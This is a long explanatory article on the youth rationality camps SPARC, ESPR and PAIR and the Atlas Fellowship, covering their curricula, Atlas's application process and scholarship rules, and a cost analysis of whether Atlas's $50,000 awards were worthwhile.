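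A calibration exercise tests whether students who say they are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time. A well-calibrated student who makes 20 such claims should get about 16 right. A student who gets only 13 right looks overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated student would get 13 or fewer right about 9% of the time by chance. The same proportion over 100 claims is 65 right, and a perfectly calibrated student would get 65 or fewer less than once in 1,000 times. Measuring calibration therefore takes many practice questions, which may be one reason to make it a contest. SPARC's organizers say on Manifund that the Fermithon is meant to improve calibration.

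Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. A claim made with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false. The overconfident student, who says "80%" but is right 65% of the time, averages 0.65 × 0.04 + 0.35 × 0.64 = 0.25. Someone who knows nothing and says "50%" every time also averages 0.25. The student knows more, but loses the whole advantage by being overconfident. Saying "65%" would have lowered the student's average to 0.23.

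ESPR's class on Bayes' theorem uses medical tests as an example. If 1% of people have a disease, then 100 out of 10,000 are ill. A test that detects 90% of cases, but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people, will be positive for 90 of the ill people and 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 90 of the 585 people who test positive are ill, or about 15%.

Many people would guess near 90%, because they forget how rare the disease is. A positive result is 18 times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one (90% compared with 5%), so it multiplies the odds of illness by 18. A second positive result, if its errors are independent of the first test's, raises the chance of illness from 15% to about 77%.

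### Causes, markets and games

SPARC's 2026 curriculum includes causal inference, which goes beyond the probability of two things occurring together to work out what causes what, often without an experiment. A classic mistake is to ignore how a group was selected. Suppose a camp has 1,000 applicants, of whom 10% are outstanding at mathematics and 10% are outstanding writers, and the two talents are unrelated. On average, 10 applicants have both talents, 90 have only the first and 90 have only the second. If the camp admits all 190, one in ten of its 100 mathematicians will be an outstanding writer, compared with all of the other 90 students. A visitor could easily conclude that mathematics makes people worse at writing, when the admissions rule alone created the pattern.

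A former trader at Jane Street, a quantitative trading firm, teaches SPARC's class on markets. In trading, poor calibration can lose money. In a common training game, a player names one price at which they will buy something of unknown value and another at which they will sell it, and the others choose whether to trade. A player who thinks the value is about 100 might offer to buy at 95 and sell at 105. A player who is less sure should set the prices further apart, because the people most eager to trade will often be those who know that a price is wrong.

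ESPR teaches game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In a well-known classroom game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is about 33. If they all work that out and pick 33, the best choice is 22, and the same reasoning continues down to 0. But most people stop after a step or two, so a player who picks 0 usually loses. The useful skill is predicting how other people will reason. SPARC runs a workshop on a related subject, negotiation, and describes good negotiation as cooperative.

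### What the students run themselves

Both camps leave much of the program to the students. SPARC made half its classes optional in 2017, at the suggestion of Ofer Grossman, a former student who had joined the staff. The classes stayed full, according to Davey. SPARC's founders also thought that conversations after class often mattered more than the class, so they scheduled time for one-on-one and group discussion. ESPR likewise reports that its alumni tend to value the other participants and the atmosphere more than the lessons. Students control the agenda on the last day of ESPR.

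Some of the projects are closer to pranks than to research. SPARC students have built a zip line to carry food between two buildings, made an origami dragon that the organizers call the largest in the world, and written software for a real-life version of a Minecraft chase game. ESPR students have taught sessions on the board game Go and on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, and persuaded the scientist Stephen Wolfram to give an online talk.

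Shen thought two of the best activities in 2017 were lightning talks and "Social Engineering", in which students went into London to persuade companies to do nice things for them. They came back with free lunches, among other things. He wished there had been more of this, because he thought the camp still favored learning over doing.

Shen's complaints about the rest of the program are more serious. That year's classes and talks covered machine learning, psychology, effective altruism, cryptocurrencies and salsa dancing. Students kept saying that they had no idea how to explain the camp to their families, which he took as a sign that they had no structure for organizing what they had learned. Students came from more countries than in 2016, which many of them loved, but this made discussion in English harder. The staff also had not agreed on their goals beforehand.

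Even so, 72% of participants gave a 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked how glad they were to have come. Shen estimated that about two-thirds took away something definite, and that about 17%, or six students, gained a lot in rationality or effective altruism. He based these estimates on a survey and his own impressions, so they are only a rough guide to one camp. They suggest that students can enjoy ESPR very much without absorbing the ideas its staff care about most.

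### How much of the teaching is about AI risk?

SPARC has taught AI for most of its history, but usually as a small part of the program. Critch's aims after the first camp mention "basic machine learning methods" as a tool for understanding large decisions, but not AI risk. AI was a much larger part of the 2015 plan for the Future of Life Institute.

Davey provides the best record of what followed, counting more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) over the summers of 2016 and 2017. Jacob Steinhardt taught "Machine Learning" and a class on TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, taught "Optimization". Paul Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding", and Michael Webb taught a class on the long-term future of AI and automation.

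If each two-week camp had ten teaching days with three seminars a day, as on SPARC's more recent timetable, the two summers had about 60 slots. Ten classes would fill a sixth of them, or a smaller share if several electives ran at once. Judging by their titles, about half of the six named classes taught ordinary technical skills that a student could use at any software company. The Future of Life Institute, which published Davey's article, helped fund SPARC and had reason to emphasize AI, so the share was probably not much larger than the article implies.

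The teachers' prominence may have mattered more than the number of hours. A 17-year-old could learn about AI from Christiano or Schulman, who were at the center of the field, and keep talking to them over dinner. Zhang said that SPARC exposed students to effective altruism but did not "push" them to join, and that it wanted to produce leaders in any field, including medicine and law. The camp's funders had a narrower hope. As late as August 2022, Good Ventures recorded that SPARC could encourage students to pursue ideas related to effective altruism and longtermism.

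The organizers of the 2026 camp list four areas on Manifund: AI literacy, estimation, causal inference and agency, by which they mean the confidence to act on one's own plans. The AI safety teachers have worked at MATS, which trains new researchers in the field, and BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on it. Another staff member works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Some students arrive interested in that kind of research.

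Finance is about as visible as AI safety. Besides the former Jane Street trader, the staff include someone from the trading firm Hudson River Trading. The guest speakers come from the hedge fund Citadel, the payments company Stripe and the AI developer Anthropic. In 2018 the guests came from Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, Dropbox and Quora. The organizers don't list class hours for 2026, so it is hard to say whether AI takes up more of the camp than it did in 2017. The subject has become less unusual, since teenagers now hear about AI risk in the news.

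Accounts of what ESPR taught are less consistent. Davey called it "explicitly focused on AI risk", but people who worked there described a much broader program. The announcement *ESPR 2018 Applications Are Open!* lists the programming language Haskell, decision theory, motivation and global health as topics, and does not mention AI. Shen wanted the 2017 camp to draw students into effective altruism and the rationality community, but met strong resistance from colleagues who preferred a playful camp where students could explore many ideas. He recalled two guest speakers on effective altruism and existential risk, and said the rest of the program was mostly on mathematical and psychological subjects. By the time he wrote about the camp, his colleagues' objections had partly persuaded him, and he mainly hoped that students would think more about helping others.

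Later announcements use different words for the AI content. One for a camp in Oxford lists "AI safety" among ESPR's subjects, while the 2026 description on ESPR's website has "AI evaluation", which usually means testing what AI systems can do and how they behave. Both list AI alongside cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. In its call for 2026 applicants, FABRIC says such lists miss what the camps are about and instead offers themes such as "Other minds are interesting" and "Why do you believe what you believe, and when did it start?"

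Students interested mainly in AI can now choose PAIR. According to PAIR's *Curriculum*, the program covers the transformer, the design behind most language models, and the mathematics of information and optimization. It also covers theories of the human mind such as predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. Students compare these theories with experiments and their own experience. The program includes the "ethical and safety aspects" of relations between AI and humans, and its stated goal is for students to think independently about AI and develop their own research ideas.

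## How did the Atlas Fellowship work, and what did its scholarship pay for?

SPARC and ESPR gave students a free camp. The Atlas Fellowship offered a similar camp and, in its first year, $50,000 as well.

On March 29, 2022, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at the FTX Future Fund, tweeted about the Atlas Fellowship, a new program for "the most talented high schoolers, all around the world". Applications were due in 12 days. *For high schoolers* (2022) shared the tweet on Marginal Revolution, a popular economics blog. The founders announced the program themselves on LessWrong on April 3 and later extended the deadline by a week, to April 17. The first session opened on June 12, so they had eight weeks to judge the applications, interview the best candidates and bring the winners to California.

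The founders argued that many of the world's problems are "bottlenecked on talent", meaning that a shortage of able people holds back progress, while talented teenagers spend their free time "rowing to get into Harvard". They wanted Atlas to give some of those teenagers the company, courage and money to start on something more important. The staff were interested in dangers from advanced AI, future pandemics and geopolitical instability. They said rationality and effective altruism had inspired Atlas, but that they wanted its community to go beyond both.

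Atlas and its main funder described the program's purpose differently. The 2023 version of *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, posted on LessWrong, said the program aimed at students' intellectual and entrepreneurial development rather than at "career plan changes". Open Philanthropy had paid for the launch from its budget for increasing the number of people who work on global catastrophic risks. A program for teenagers can hardly increase that number without changing some students' career plans, or at least influencing students who have not made any.

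### The application

Atlas found applicants partly through nominations. In 2022 it offered $500 to anyone whose nominee won a place. Nominations served only to publicize the program and did not improve a student's chances.

An outreach guide from Atlas Fellowship (2022) describes a three-stage application: a form that took less than an hour, a second form that took three to five hours, and an interview by invitation. Atlas also promised "No essays" in the guide, because it did not want the polished personal statements that American colleges ask for. The stages were much the same in 2023. Students heard within three weeks whether they had passed the first stage. The interview was a 30-minute video call, which Atlas sometimes followed with another individual or group interview.

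The first stage included logic puzzles, one of which Atlas published on its website. In it, Aisha is studying Brett's genes, Brett is studying Carmen's, and Carmen is studying Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius don't, and we don't know whether Carmen does. The question is whether anyone with the gene is studying someone without it.

The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "can't say", according to Lumiere Education's *All You Need to Know About Becoming an Atlas Fellow*. "Can't say" is tempting because the question seems to depend on Carmen. But she either has the gene or lacks it, and we can check both cases:

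- If Carmen has the gene, she is studying Darius, who lacks it.
- If Carmen lacks the gene, Brett has it and is studying her.

The answer is therefore "yes", even though we can't tell which pair makes it true. Aisha is a distraction, because she lacks the gene and can't be the person we are looking for. The answer would still be "yes" if we put ten more people with unknown genes between Brett and Darius, each studying the next, because a line that starts with someone who has the gene and ends with someone who lacks it must switch from one to the other somewhere.

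The second stage had more open-ended questions, such as whether human food or human music would appeal more to aliens. Nobody can look up the answer, so the staff could judge only the reasoning. A student might choose music, arguing that taste evolved to tell humans which chemicals nourish or poison them, and that a creature with a different chemistry might not be able to eat our food. The student might add that rhythm and repetition are simpler patterns that many kinds of creature could detect. Another student might reply that aliens could detect a pattern without enjoying it.

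The application also asked students to analyze an essay on AI risk. A Fellow who later taught at the summer sessions thought the size of the scholarship gave applicants a strong reason to understand the essay's argument and reply to it well. In a testimonial on Atlas's website, a Fellow from Moldova praised the selection process for "articles making me question things I usually took for granted". The reading therefore introduced some of Atlas's ideas to many students who never won a place.

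The organizers said they selected for "rationality, intelligence, and agency" and not for "value alignment" (sharing the staff's values). Asking for a counterargument fits that aim because it rewards careful reading more than agreement.

The website listed four traits and said that a promising applicant would probably have at least three:

- **Intellectual ability.** Evidence could include an olympiad medal, original research, or an SAT score of at least 1500 out of 1600.
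- **Agency.** Atlas wanted students who invented their own solutions and took on ambitious projects without being told to.
- **An affinity for truth.** This meant looking for ideas that challenged one's opinions, and changing those opinions when the evidence went against them.
- **Intellectual curiosity.** The examples included a deep knowledge of plants or of the customs of medieval Chinese peasants.

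Another list on the same site also included an interest in "rationality and cognition", with the example of a student who enjoyed talking about cognitive biases. That would have favored teenagers who were already reading the same things as the staff. This list seems to have been for applicants in India, because its example of a good test score was a rank in the top 1,000 on the country's engineering entrance exam.

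Lumiere Education, a company that sells research programs to high school students, reports that Atlas chose 128 Fellows from more than 7,000 applicants in 2022. It gives no source, so these numbers are only a rough guide. They imply an acceptance rate of about 1.8%, which would make an average applicant's chance at $50,000 worth at most about $900. That is a good return on a first form that took less than an hour, which helps explain how a program that was little known in March attracted thousands of teenagers by mid-April.

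### The $50,000

The scholarship covered more than an ordinary college scholarship does. Atlas called it "professional development funding" and let Fellows spend it on college tuition, textbooks, technology and professional travel. It could also support them during an unpaid internship. One of the founders later wrote that the money was for educational purposes only, which is narrower than the published rules.

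Fellows did not receive the money at once. Atlas put it, after tax, into a trust that its own team managed. The $50,000 was therefore the amount before tax, and a Fellow who owed 20%, for example, would have had $40,000 to spend. At 18, each Fellow could choose between two ways of taking it:

1. **Yearly withdrawals.** The student sent Atlas a request each year, stating how much they wanted and what it was for. Atlas would send them whatever was left after they finished their undergraduate degree.
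2. **A lump sum.** Atlas paid the whole amount directly to the student.

The main advantage of yearly withdrawals was protection against scholarship displacement, which happens when a college reduces its own financial aid because a student has won money elsewhere. Suppose a college costs $80,000 a year, calculates that a family can afford $20,000, and offers the student a $60,000 grant. If the student reports a $50,000 scholarship for that year, the college may cut its grant to $10,000. The family would still pay $20,000, and the college would gain the whole value of the scholarship.

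A student who withdrew only $3,000 that year, for a laptop and a research trip, would risk losing at most $3,000 of their college grant. The rest could stay in the trust until after graduation, when withdrawing it could no longer reduce the grant. A lump sum might also reduce aid for more than one year, because many colleges count a student's savings when they decide how much aid to give. The trust probably didn't protect aid completely, since some colleges also ask about money held in trust.

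The lump sum suited students who had no financial aid to protect, or who wanted to start a project right away. It was also much harder to supervise, because Atlas could question a yearly request before paying it but had little practical control over money already in a Fellow's bank account. The same was true of anything left over at graduation. The scholarship could therefore be almost unrestricted in practice, even though its rules limited how the money could be used.

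Fellows seem to have spent the money slowly. One reported in early 2023 that many fellows had not touched it, some had spent a few thousand dollars and some had paid for their first semester of college. Another had considered a gap year at a company abroad without knowing whether the job would pay, and expected the scholarship to make this possible. These are only two people's accounts, but slow spending would be unsurprising because the fellows were teenagers, mostly still at school or in their first year of college. By early 2023, people were already disputing whether fellows needed so much money.

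The delay also helps explain why published totals for Atlas's first year disagree. Cause IQ's *Atlas Fellowship*, which summarizes the nonprofit's tax filing, gives expenses of $3.5 million for 2022, while Lucido Data's *Atlas Fellowship Inc* gives $8.1 million. A hundred scholarships of $50,000 come to $5 million, so the lower total can't include all the money Atlas had promised.

The higher figure probably includes the scholarships, because the $4.6 million difference is close to what Atlas would have recorded for about 100 full scholarships. Atlas counted each one at its "net present value" when it made the award, according to Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*. That value is slightly less than the amount promised, since a dollar due in several years is worth less than a dollar today. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Atlas corrected its accounts after the first filing.

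### Smaller awards and the Atlas Fund

Atlas also gave money to students who narrowly missed a place. In 2022, it planned to give about 500 finalists $1,000 and five books each. A separate award, Atlas India, was worth $12,000, less than a quarter of the main scholarship, and about 20 students were expected to receive it. The award may have been smaller because living costs and tuition are generally lower in India, though a Fellow who hoped to study in the United States would have faced the same fees as anyone else.

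The Atlas Fund was a $1 million pool, separate from the scholarship, for Fellows who wanted to learn something, try an experiment or start a company. It offered quick grants in many countries and also made investments, for which Atlas worked with the venture capital firm Metaplanet.

It is hard to tell how much of the $1 million Fellows used. Intellispect's *Atlas Fellowship*, drawn from the 2023 tax filing, describes four projects that received grants that year: a digital system for tracking school attendance, an educational platform for children in Indonesia, a network of air quality sensors in India, and an organization that works on making AI trustworthy. The first three sound like projects that Fellows might have started, but the filing does not connect them to the Atlas Fund. The grants were also small. The nonprofit gave $27,575 to American organizations that year, including $11,375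 to FAR AI, which does AI safety research.

Mentors also advised fellows on internships and on applying to leading universities in the United States and the United Kingdom. Fellows had a chat server where they could look for collaborators.

### The summer program

The 2022 program had five 11-day sessions. Four were in Berkeley, in a building next to the university campus, and one was near Oxford. The sessions ranged in size from 8 to 31 students.

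Sources differ on how many students came. The website lists 111 Fellows from 18 countries, while the nonprofit's tax filing reports 106 participants. Both describe five sessions of 11 days, so the difference can't come from counting an extra session. Most likely, five people won the scholarship but did not attend. Atlas let its Fellows choose whether to attend, and in 2023 it awarded 99 scholarships but had only 88 participants. However, the organizers' 2023 announcement called all 111 people "participants", though it may have used the word loosely. Lumiere Education's figure of 128 may include winners who turned down a place, or the students in Atlas India.

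A SPARC student would have found much of the teaching familiar. The core subjects in 2023 were epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs), markets, agency, mathematical modeling and integrity. Students practiced Fermi estimates and Bayesian reasoning. They also learned to look for the evidence that bears most directly on a question, which LessWrong readers call "hugging the query". For instance, if an engineer says that a bridge is safe, the engineer's qualifications are useful evidence, but less so to someone who can check the load calculations.

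A Fellow from India remembered finding "arbitrages in prediction markets" in 2022. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. An arbitrage is a set of trades that makes money whatever happens. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins costs 55 cents in one market, and a contract that pays $1 if the same candidate loses costs 38 cents in another. Someone who buys both spends 93 cents and is certain to receive $1, a profit of 7 cents before fees. The profit exists only because traders in the two markets disagree about the candidate's chances.

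Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Program* reproduces a sample day, which included four to seven hours of optional workshops and activities. The morning began with a "rant" about paradoxes in thermodynamics. Later activities included forecasting, machine learning and fighting with foam swords. One challenge was to build a working food delivery startup. In the evening, students could juggle, solve puzzles or trade in a market.

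Students needed more initiative under this schedule than they would under a school timetable. They could skip every class and keep the scholarship, so the staff had to make the classes interesting enough to compete with conversation and board games. Two students at the same session could also have had very different amounts of teaching about AI or any other subject.

### The 2023 redesign

The table compares the two years. The number of full scholarships stayed about the same, but each was worth a fifth as much in the second year.

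| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Full scholarship** | $50,000; $12,000 for Atlas India | $10,000 |
| **Finalists** | About 500 planned; $1,000 and five books | 134; $1,000 and one book |
| **Ages** | 14–19 | 13–19 |
| **Final deadline for the first form** | April 17 | May 14 |
| **First session** | June 12 | July 15 |
| **Sessions** | Five: four in Berkeley, one near Oxford | Three, all in Berkeley |
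| **Participants** | 106 or 111 | 88 |

In 2023, applicants who submitted the first form on the last possible day had only two days to complete the second, which could take five hours. Interviews ran from May 22 to 28, and Atlas planned to announce the Fellows on June 10. It scheduled sessions for July and August and said it might add others in November and December if it received enough good applications. The tax filing lists three sessions, so one of the later ones probably went ahead.

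According to its website, the 2023 program would have "a special focus on artificial intelligence". Fellows from 2022 had already described playing with AI models and learning about AI safety. In the sample day from Grantable, three of the ten daytime activities and electives were about AI: machine learning, the risks of artificial general intelligence, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a neural network. The other electives included climate solutions, hacker ethics and the scientific method. If this day was typical, a student could spend a good part of the program on AI or avoid most of it.

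Atlas also encouraged Fellows to keep working together after they went home. With help from staff, they could set up eight-week group projects, such as reading essays about meaning and belonging, modeling infectious diseases with a professor, or studying deep learning with a tutor.

The organizers gave no reason for the smaller scholarship in their 2023 announcement, but the most obvious one is lack of money. Atlas had lost one of its two main funders when FTX collapsed. The two grants that Open Philanthropy recommended afterward, the second of which appears in Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* (2023), came to $3.8 million. Paying $50,000 to each of the 99 Fellows would have cost $4.95 million, not including venue and travel, while paying them $10,000 each cost $990,000.

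Criticism may have contributed to the lower amount. EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*, a page that collects posts about the program, lists a February 4, 2023, post asking why 100 high school students needed $50,000 each. The announcement of the $10,000 scholarship appeared there on April 20. The timing suggests a connection, but the organizers may already have decided on the reduction after FTX collapsed.

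The smaller scholarship was also an unintended test of whether Atlas had needed to offer so much. If the money had been the main attraction, many of the strongest applicants should have stayed away in 2023. Atlas filled 99 places that year, which is only weak evidence that they still applied, because even a large drop from 7,000 applicants would have left plenty to choose from. A proper comparison would need the applicants' scores from both years, marked to the same standard.

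Atlas closed after its second year but still owed money to its Fellows. According to Intellispect, the nonprofit had $3.1 million in grants left to pay and $2.9 million in cash at the end of 2023. Impala reports that Atlas was still making payments in 2024, when Fellows requested money for approved academic or professional expenses.

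## Was the money well spent?

Atlas opened in spring 2022, when many effective altruists were already uneasy about how quickly their movement had become rich. Its $50,000 scholarship soon became a standard example in debates about that wealth.

### The worries of 2022

In March 2022, Nathan Young wrote in *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* that a typical member of the movement could probably get $10,000 more easily than a year earlier. He had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university. He had seen little evidence that the large funds had lowered their standards for ordinary grants, but he worried that outsiders would think the movement was full of "grifters".

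A month later, the pseudonymous CitizenTen (2022), in *The Vultures Are Circling*, made the harsher claim that people were learning to fake an interest in the movement's causes to get grants, and that a scholarship "larger than most adult's yearly income" would tempt teenagers to cheat. When a reader asked for evidence, CitizenTen said it was "just hearsay, anecdotes, and people that I've talked to". CitizenTen also wrote that sincere applicants still far outnumbered insincere ones, and that funders should keep making risky grants to young people. The post was a reasonable warning about incentives, but it contained no evidence about Atlas applicants.

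Other members worried about slower effects. Free flights and retreats might seem self-serving to idealistic newcomers and put them off. A student whose travel and friendships depended on longtermist money would also have a reason not to examine longtermism too closely. Some replied that thrift had drawbacks too. Groups had refused to pay for things that were plainly worth the money, and some job candidates asked why such important work didn't pay more.

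FTX collapsed in November 2022, before the movement had settled any of this. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) lists six other popular posts on the subject from March to May 2022. Its author returned to the question because employees of AI companies were preparing to donate large sums.

The argument about Atlas itself resumed in February 2023, when a former SPARC student whom Atlas had rejected asked on the EA Forum why 100 high schoolers needed $50,000 each. The post drew 89 comments. The poster also leaked documents and made unchecked claims about individuals, which someone at Atlas gave as the reason for not responding. Fellows and bystanders therefore provided most of the defense.

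### What a place cost

The poster added up the prizes Atlas had offered in its first year and got $6.74 million: $5 million for 100 Fellows, $240,000 for 20 students in India, $500,000 for 500 finalists and $1 million for the Atlas Fund. After allowing for instructors, travel and the venue, they estimated that each Fellow cost $80,000 to $90,000.

This was a little high, judging by Atlas's tax returns. Lucido Data's figure of $8.1 million for 2022 comes to about $77,000 for each of the 106 students who attended, though some of that money went to finalists. Impala, which lists the same return under 2023, shows that $6.1 million of the total was grants. The other $2 million, for staff, premises, advertising and other expenses, comes to about $19,000 per student.

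The scholarship fell by four-fifths in 2023, but the cost per student fell by only about a third because other expenses rose. Intellispect reports $1.13 million for premises alone, more than Atlas awarded to all its Fellows and finalists that year. Atlas earned $364,000 of this back in rent. In 2024, when it had no students, it spent $604,000 on offices, premises and information technology, probably because it had a lease to pay. Vollmer wrote in Atlas Fellowship's closing letter that he had hoped to take hundreds of students a year, and larger premises would have made more sense for a program of that size.

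SPARC is far cheaper. On Manifund, its organizers put the cost of the camp at $100,000 to $150,000 a year for about 30 students and 11 days. At the top of that range, the camp costs about $450 per student per day.

| | Students | Total cost | Cost per student | Cost per student without awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlas, 2022** | 106 | $8.1 million | $77,000 | $19,000 |
| **Atlas, 2023** | 88 | $4.5 million | $51,000 | $39,000 |
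| **SPARC, 2026** | About 30 | $100,000–$150,000 | $3,300–$5,000 | $3,300–$5,000 |

Even without the awards, a place at Atlas cost nearly four times SPARC's upper figure in 2022 and nearly eight times in 2023. The comparison somewhat understates SPARC's cost, because volunteers have done much of its work and the budget doesn't include the value of their time. Atlas also had to build an organization from scratch, judge thousands of applications and bring in students from 18 countries, and it kept advising Fellows after the summer. These differences could explain much of the gap in 2022, but they don't explain why the cost doubled in the second year.

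The people arguing in February 2023 had none of these figures. According to Cause IQ, the tax authorities received Atlas's first return on November 15, 2023, the month the program closed. Much of the discussion was about an expensive coffee table in which a moving magnet drew patterns in sand. Someone at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, explained that Vollmer had thought the purchase excessive and that Lightcone had bought the table from Atlas at the listed price, so Atlas ended up paying nothing for it. Even an $8,000 table would have been 0.1% of Atlas's expenses for 2022.

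### Would a smaller prize have attracted the same students?

The poster asked why Atlas offered $50,000 if $25,000 would have attracted 80% to 90% of the same applicants, and suspected that even $5,000 with no conditions would have worked as well. SPARC and ESPR attract olympiad medalists without offering scholarships, and Non-Trivial's first fellowship paid $500.

Defenders replied that other programs for ambitious young people pay similar amounts. The Thiel Fellowship, for example, gives $100,000. They also argued that a few people achieve far more than the rest, so one student from the top 1% could be worth more than ten from the top 5%. If so, it would make sense to pay tens of thousands of dollars more to attract that student. But the commenters had no data on how applicants respond to the size of an award. One commenter who defended Atlas on other points guessed that $10,000 to $30,000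 would have been better.

The poster's own numbers can help show what the larger award had to achieve to be worthwhile. If a $25,000 scholarship would have attracted 90 of the same 100 Fellows, Atlas could have saved $2.5 million by offering it and given the other ten places to the next-best applicants. The second $25,000 per Fellow would then have paid for ten better students, at $250,000 each. If it changed 20 places, the cost would have been $125,000 each.

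That might be a bargain if one of the ten became an exceptional researcher. The olympiad studies lend this hope some support, since they found the largest differences at the very top. But Atlas had thousands of applicants, and its staff would have had only a few weeks to tell the 95th best from the 105th. Shen, who interviewed applicants for ESPR, doubted that he could tell the 20th from the 50th. If Atlas's interviewers were no better at this, most of the extra money bought very little.

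### Did it attract people who only wanted the cash?

CitizenTen's warning applies best to grants for people who say they care about a cause. Atlas's application was harder to game by feigning concern about AI, because it included logic puzzles and the organizers said they did not select students for sharing their values.

A more likely problem is that an able student applies honestly, enjoys the summer and then follows the career they had already planned. If the funder is paying to change careers, the money spent on that student has achieved nothing. A larger prize will attract more such students along with the ones the funder wants.

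One commenter, who had worked on several talent camps, was surprised that Atlas promised the money before meeting the students in person. Staff could have judged the students much better after spending 11 days with them. But students competing for $50,000 would have had a strong reason to agree with the staff, or to appear to. Under Atlas's rules, they could ignore the lessons without losing the money. A Fellow who later taught at the camp said that most of the students he kept in touch with had nevertheless stayed interested in AI risk, but he admitted that those were the students most likely to do so.

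This is an advantage of an unconditional award, especially given the worry that money would discourage people from questioning longtermism. But Atlas could have had the same advantage with a smaller sum.

### Did the students need the money?

The poster had heard from friends that many Fellows' parents could already pay for college. Another Fellow disagreed, and cited a poll in which Vollmer had asked Fellows whether they would benefit from a scholarship covering the full cost of college. About 50 to 60 replied:

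- 7 said their parents were already paying for everything.
- 9 already had a full scholarship.
- 36 said a full scholarship would help their career or let them borrow less.

In addition, 23 said they would attend a better college than their current or planned one if money were no concern.

These answers are some evidence that money made a difference to most Fellows, but they are weak evidence of need. About half the Fellows are missing from the poll, and those worried about college costs had the most reason to reply. A critic pointed out that anyone who thought Atlas might soon offer full scholarships had an incentive to say yes. Free college is also a much larger benefit than $50,000, and a student from a comfortable family could truthfully say it would help. The poll included no question about family income.

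If we take the poll at face value anyway, the first two groups make up 16 of the 52 people counted, or 31%. Withholding the scholarship from the same share of 100 Fellows would have saved about $1.5 million, but the remaining scholarships would still have cost $3.5 million. A means test, which limits awards to families below a certain income, would therefore have answered the complaint about rich students without making Atlas cheap.

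Defenders had two reasons to include students from rich families. Parents who will pay for Harvard may refuse to pay for a year of independent research, so a teenager with wealthy parents can have no money to spend. And if the scholarship is meant to attract talent, a rich student may need a larger offer than a poor one. The second argument is logical, but it leads to the odd policy of giving the most money to the students who need it least. It also assumes that rich students would not come for the camp alone, though they do at SPARC.

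The post also asked how Atlas was finding students nobody else had found, since it seemed to recruit many of them through olympiads. Universities and employers already compete for national medalists from rich countries. Another commenter, a finalist, proposed awards of $20,000 for most of the world and $10,000 for countries such as the United States, Canada and Britain. This would have been consistent with Agarwal and Gaule's finding that talented contestants from poor countries are the most likely to leave mathematics. Atlas did nearly the opposite in 2022, when it offered students in India a separate award of $12,000.

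### Freedom to do something other than college

Several people defended the scholarship because Fellows could spend it on things other than tuition, while most large scholarships must go toward college. A teenager with a research idea usually has no way to pay for a tutor, a trip to a conference or a few months' rent. One commenter recalled having to sell corporate software and teach mathematics to support his early research, and thought $50,000 would have given him far more freedom.

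Skeptics replied that effective altruist funders already gave grants to promising young people with good projects. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, pays living expenses for people starting out in research. But applicants may wait a long time for a decision, and they need a fairly clear plan. The commenter who had sold software got one of the fund's grants only after he had settled on a research direction, and he said his application would have been awkward before then.

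The scholarship filled a gap for people who were still exploring. But many Fellows were too young to need it yet, and the Atlas Fund could have paid for a conference or an experiment when they were ready. The scholarship's main advantage over the Fund was that Fellows could plan ahead without wondering whether a funder would say yes. Some may well have made bolder decisions as a result, but a scholarship of $10,000 or $20,000 would have covered many of the same plans.

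### The comparison with malaria

Effective altruists often judge spending by what the same money could do elsewhere, and they usually compare it with charities that prevent malaria. Giving What We Can's *We should've done it in 1955* cites GiveWell's estimate that saving a child's life from malaria costs $5,000 on average. At that price, the money for one $50,000 scholarship could have saved ten lives, and the money for a place costing $85,000 could have saved 17. Atlas's expenses for 2022 to 2024 come to $13.4 million, enough to save almost 2,700 lives.

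The Fellow who had taught at the camp accepted the challenge and predicted that the first year's students would collectively save more than 2,000 lives, roughly the number that $10 million could have saved from malaria. He admitted he had no hard evidence. He reasoned that fewer than 500 people worked full-time on AI alignment, while about 60 Fellows planned to study computer science, mathematics or something similar. If five of them joined the field because of Atlas, the field would grow by at least 1%.

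Whether this is worth 2,000 lives depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, how much one more researcher can reduce the danger, and how much weight to give people who have not yet been born. A longtermist can assign each researcher an enormous value by making assumptions that someone else would reject, and no result from the camps could settle that disagreement. The malaria figure is much more certain because it is based on what nets and medicine do for children now.

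Also, Open Philanthropy would probably not have given the money to malaria charities if it had rejected Atlas. It paid for Atlas from a budget for reducing catastrophic risks, so the realistic alternatives were other programs with the same aim, possibly including more places at cheaper camps. A critic can fairly object to how Open Philanthropy divided its money between budgets, but that objection is to longtermist grantmaking in general and applies to SPARC as much as to Atlas.

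### The price of one more AI safety career

To compare the camps by their funders' own standard, we need the cost of each additional AI safety career. This is the cost per student divided by the share of students who enter the field because of the program.

The table uses $5,000 for SPARC, the upper figure, and $85,000 for Atlas, the middle of the poster's estimate. The percentages are assumptions chosen for illustration.

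| Assumed share who change course | At $5,000 per student | At $85,000 per student |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | $500,000 | $8.5 million |
| **5%** | $100,000 | $1.7 million |
| **20%** | $25,000 | $425,000 |

The more expensive program has to change 17 times as many careers per student to be equally cost-effective. If the cheaper camp changes 1% of its students' careers, the more expensive one must change 17%. If the cheaper camp changes 5%, the other must change 85%, which is hard to imagine for any program lasting 11 days. If the cheaper camp changes 20%, the more expensive one would be less cost-effective even if it changed every student's career.

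A program can still be worth its cost without being the cheapest. If a funder values each additional researcher at $1 million, a program that costs $85,000 per student breaks even when 8.5% of students become researchers who otherwise wouldn't have. That is eight or nine out of 100 Fellows, or one if the funder values each additional researcher at $10 million.

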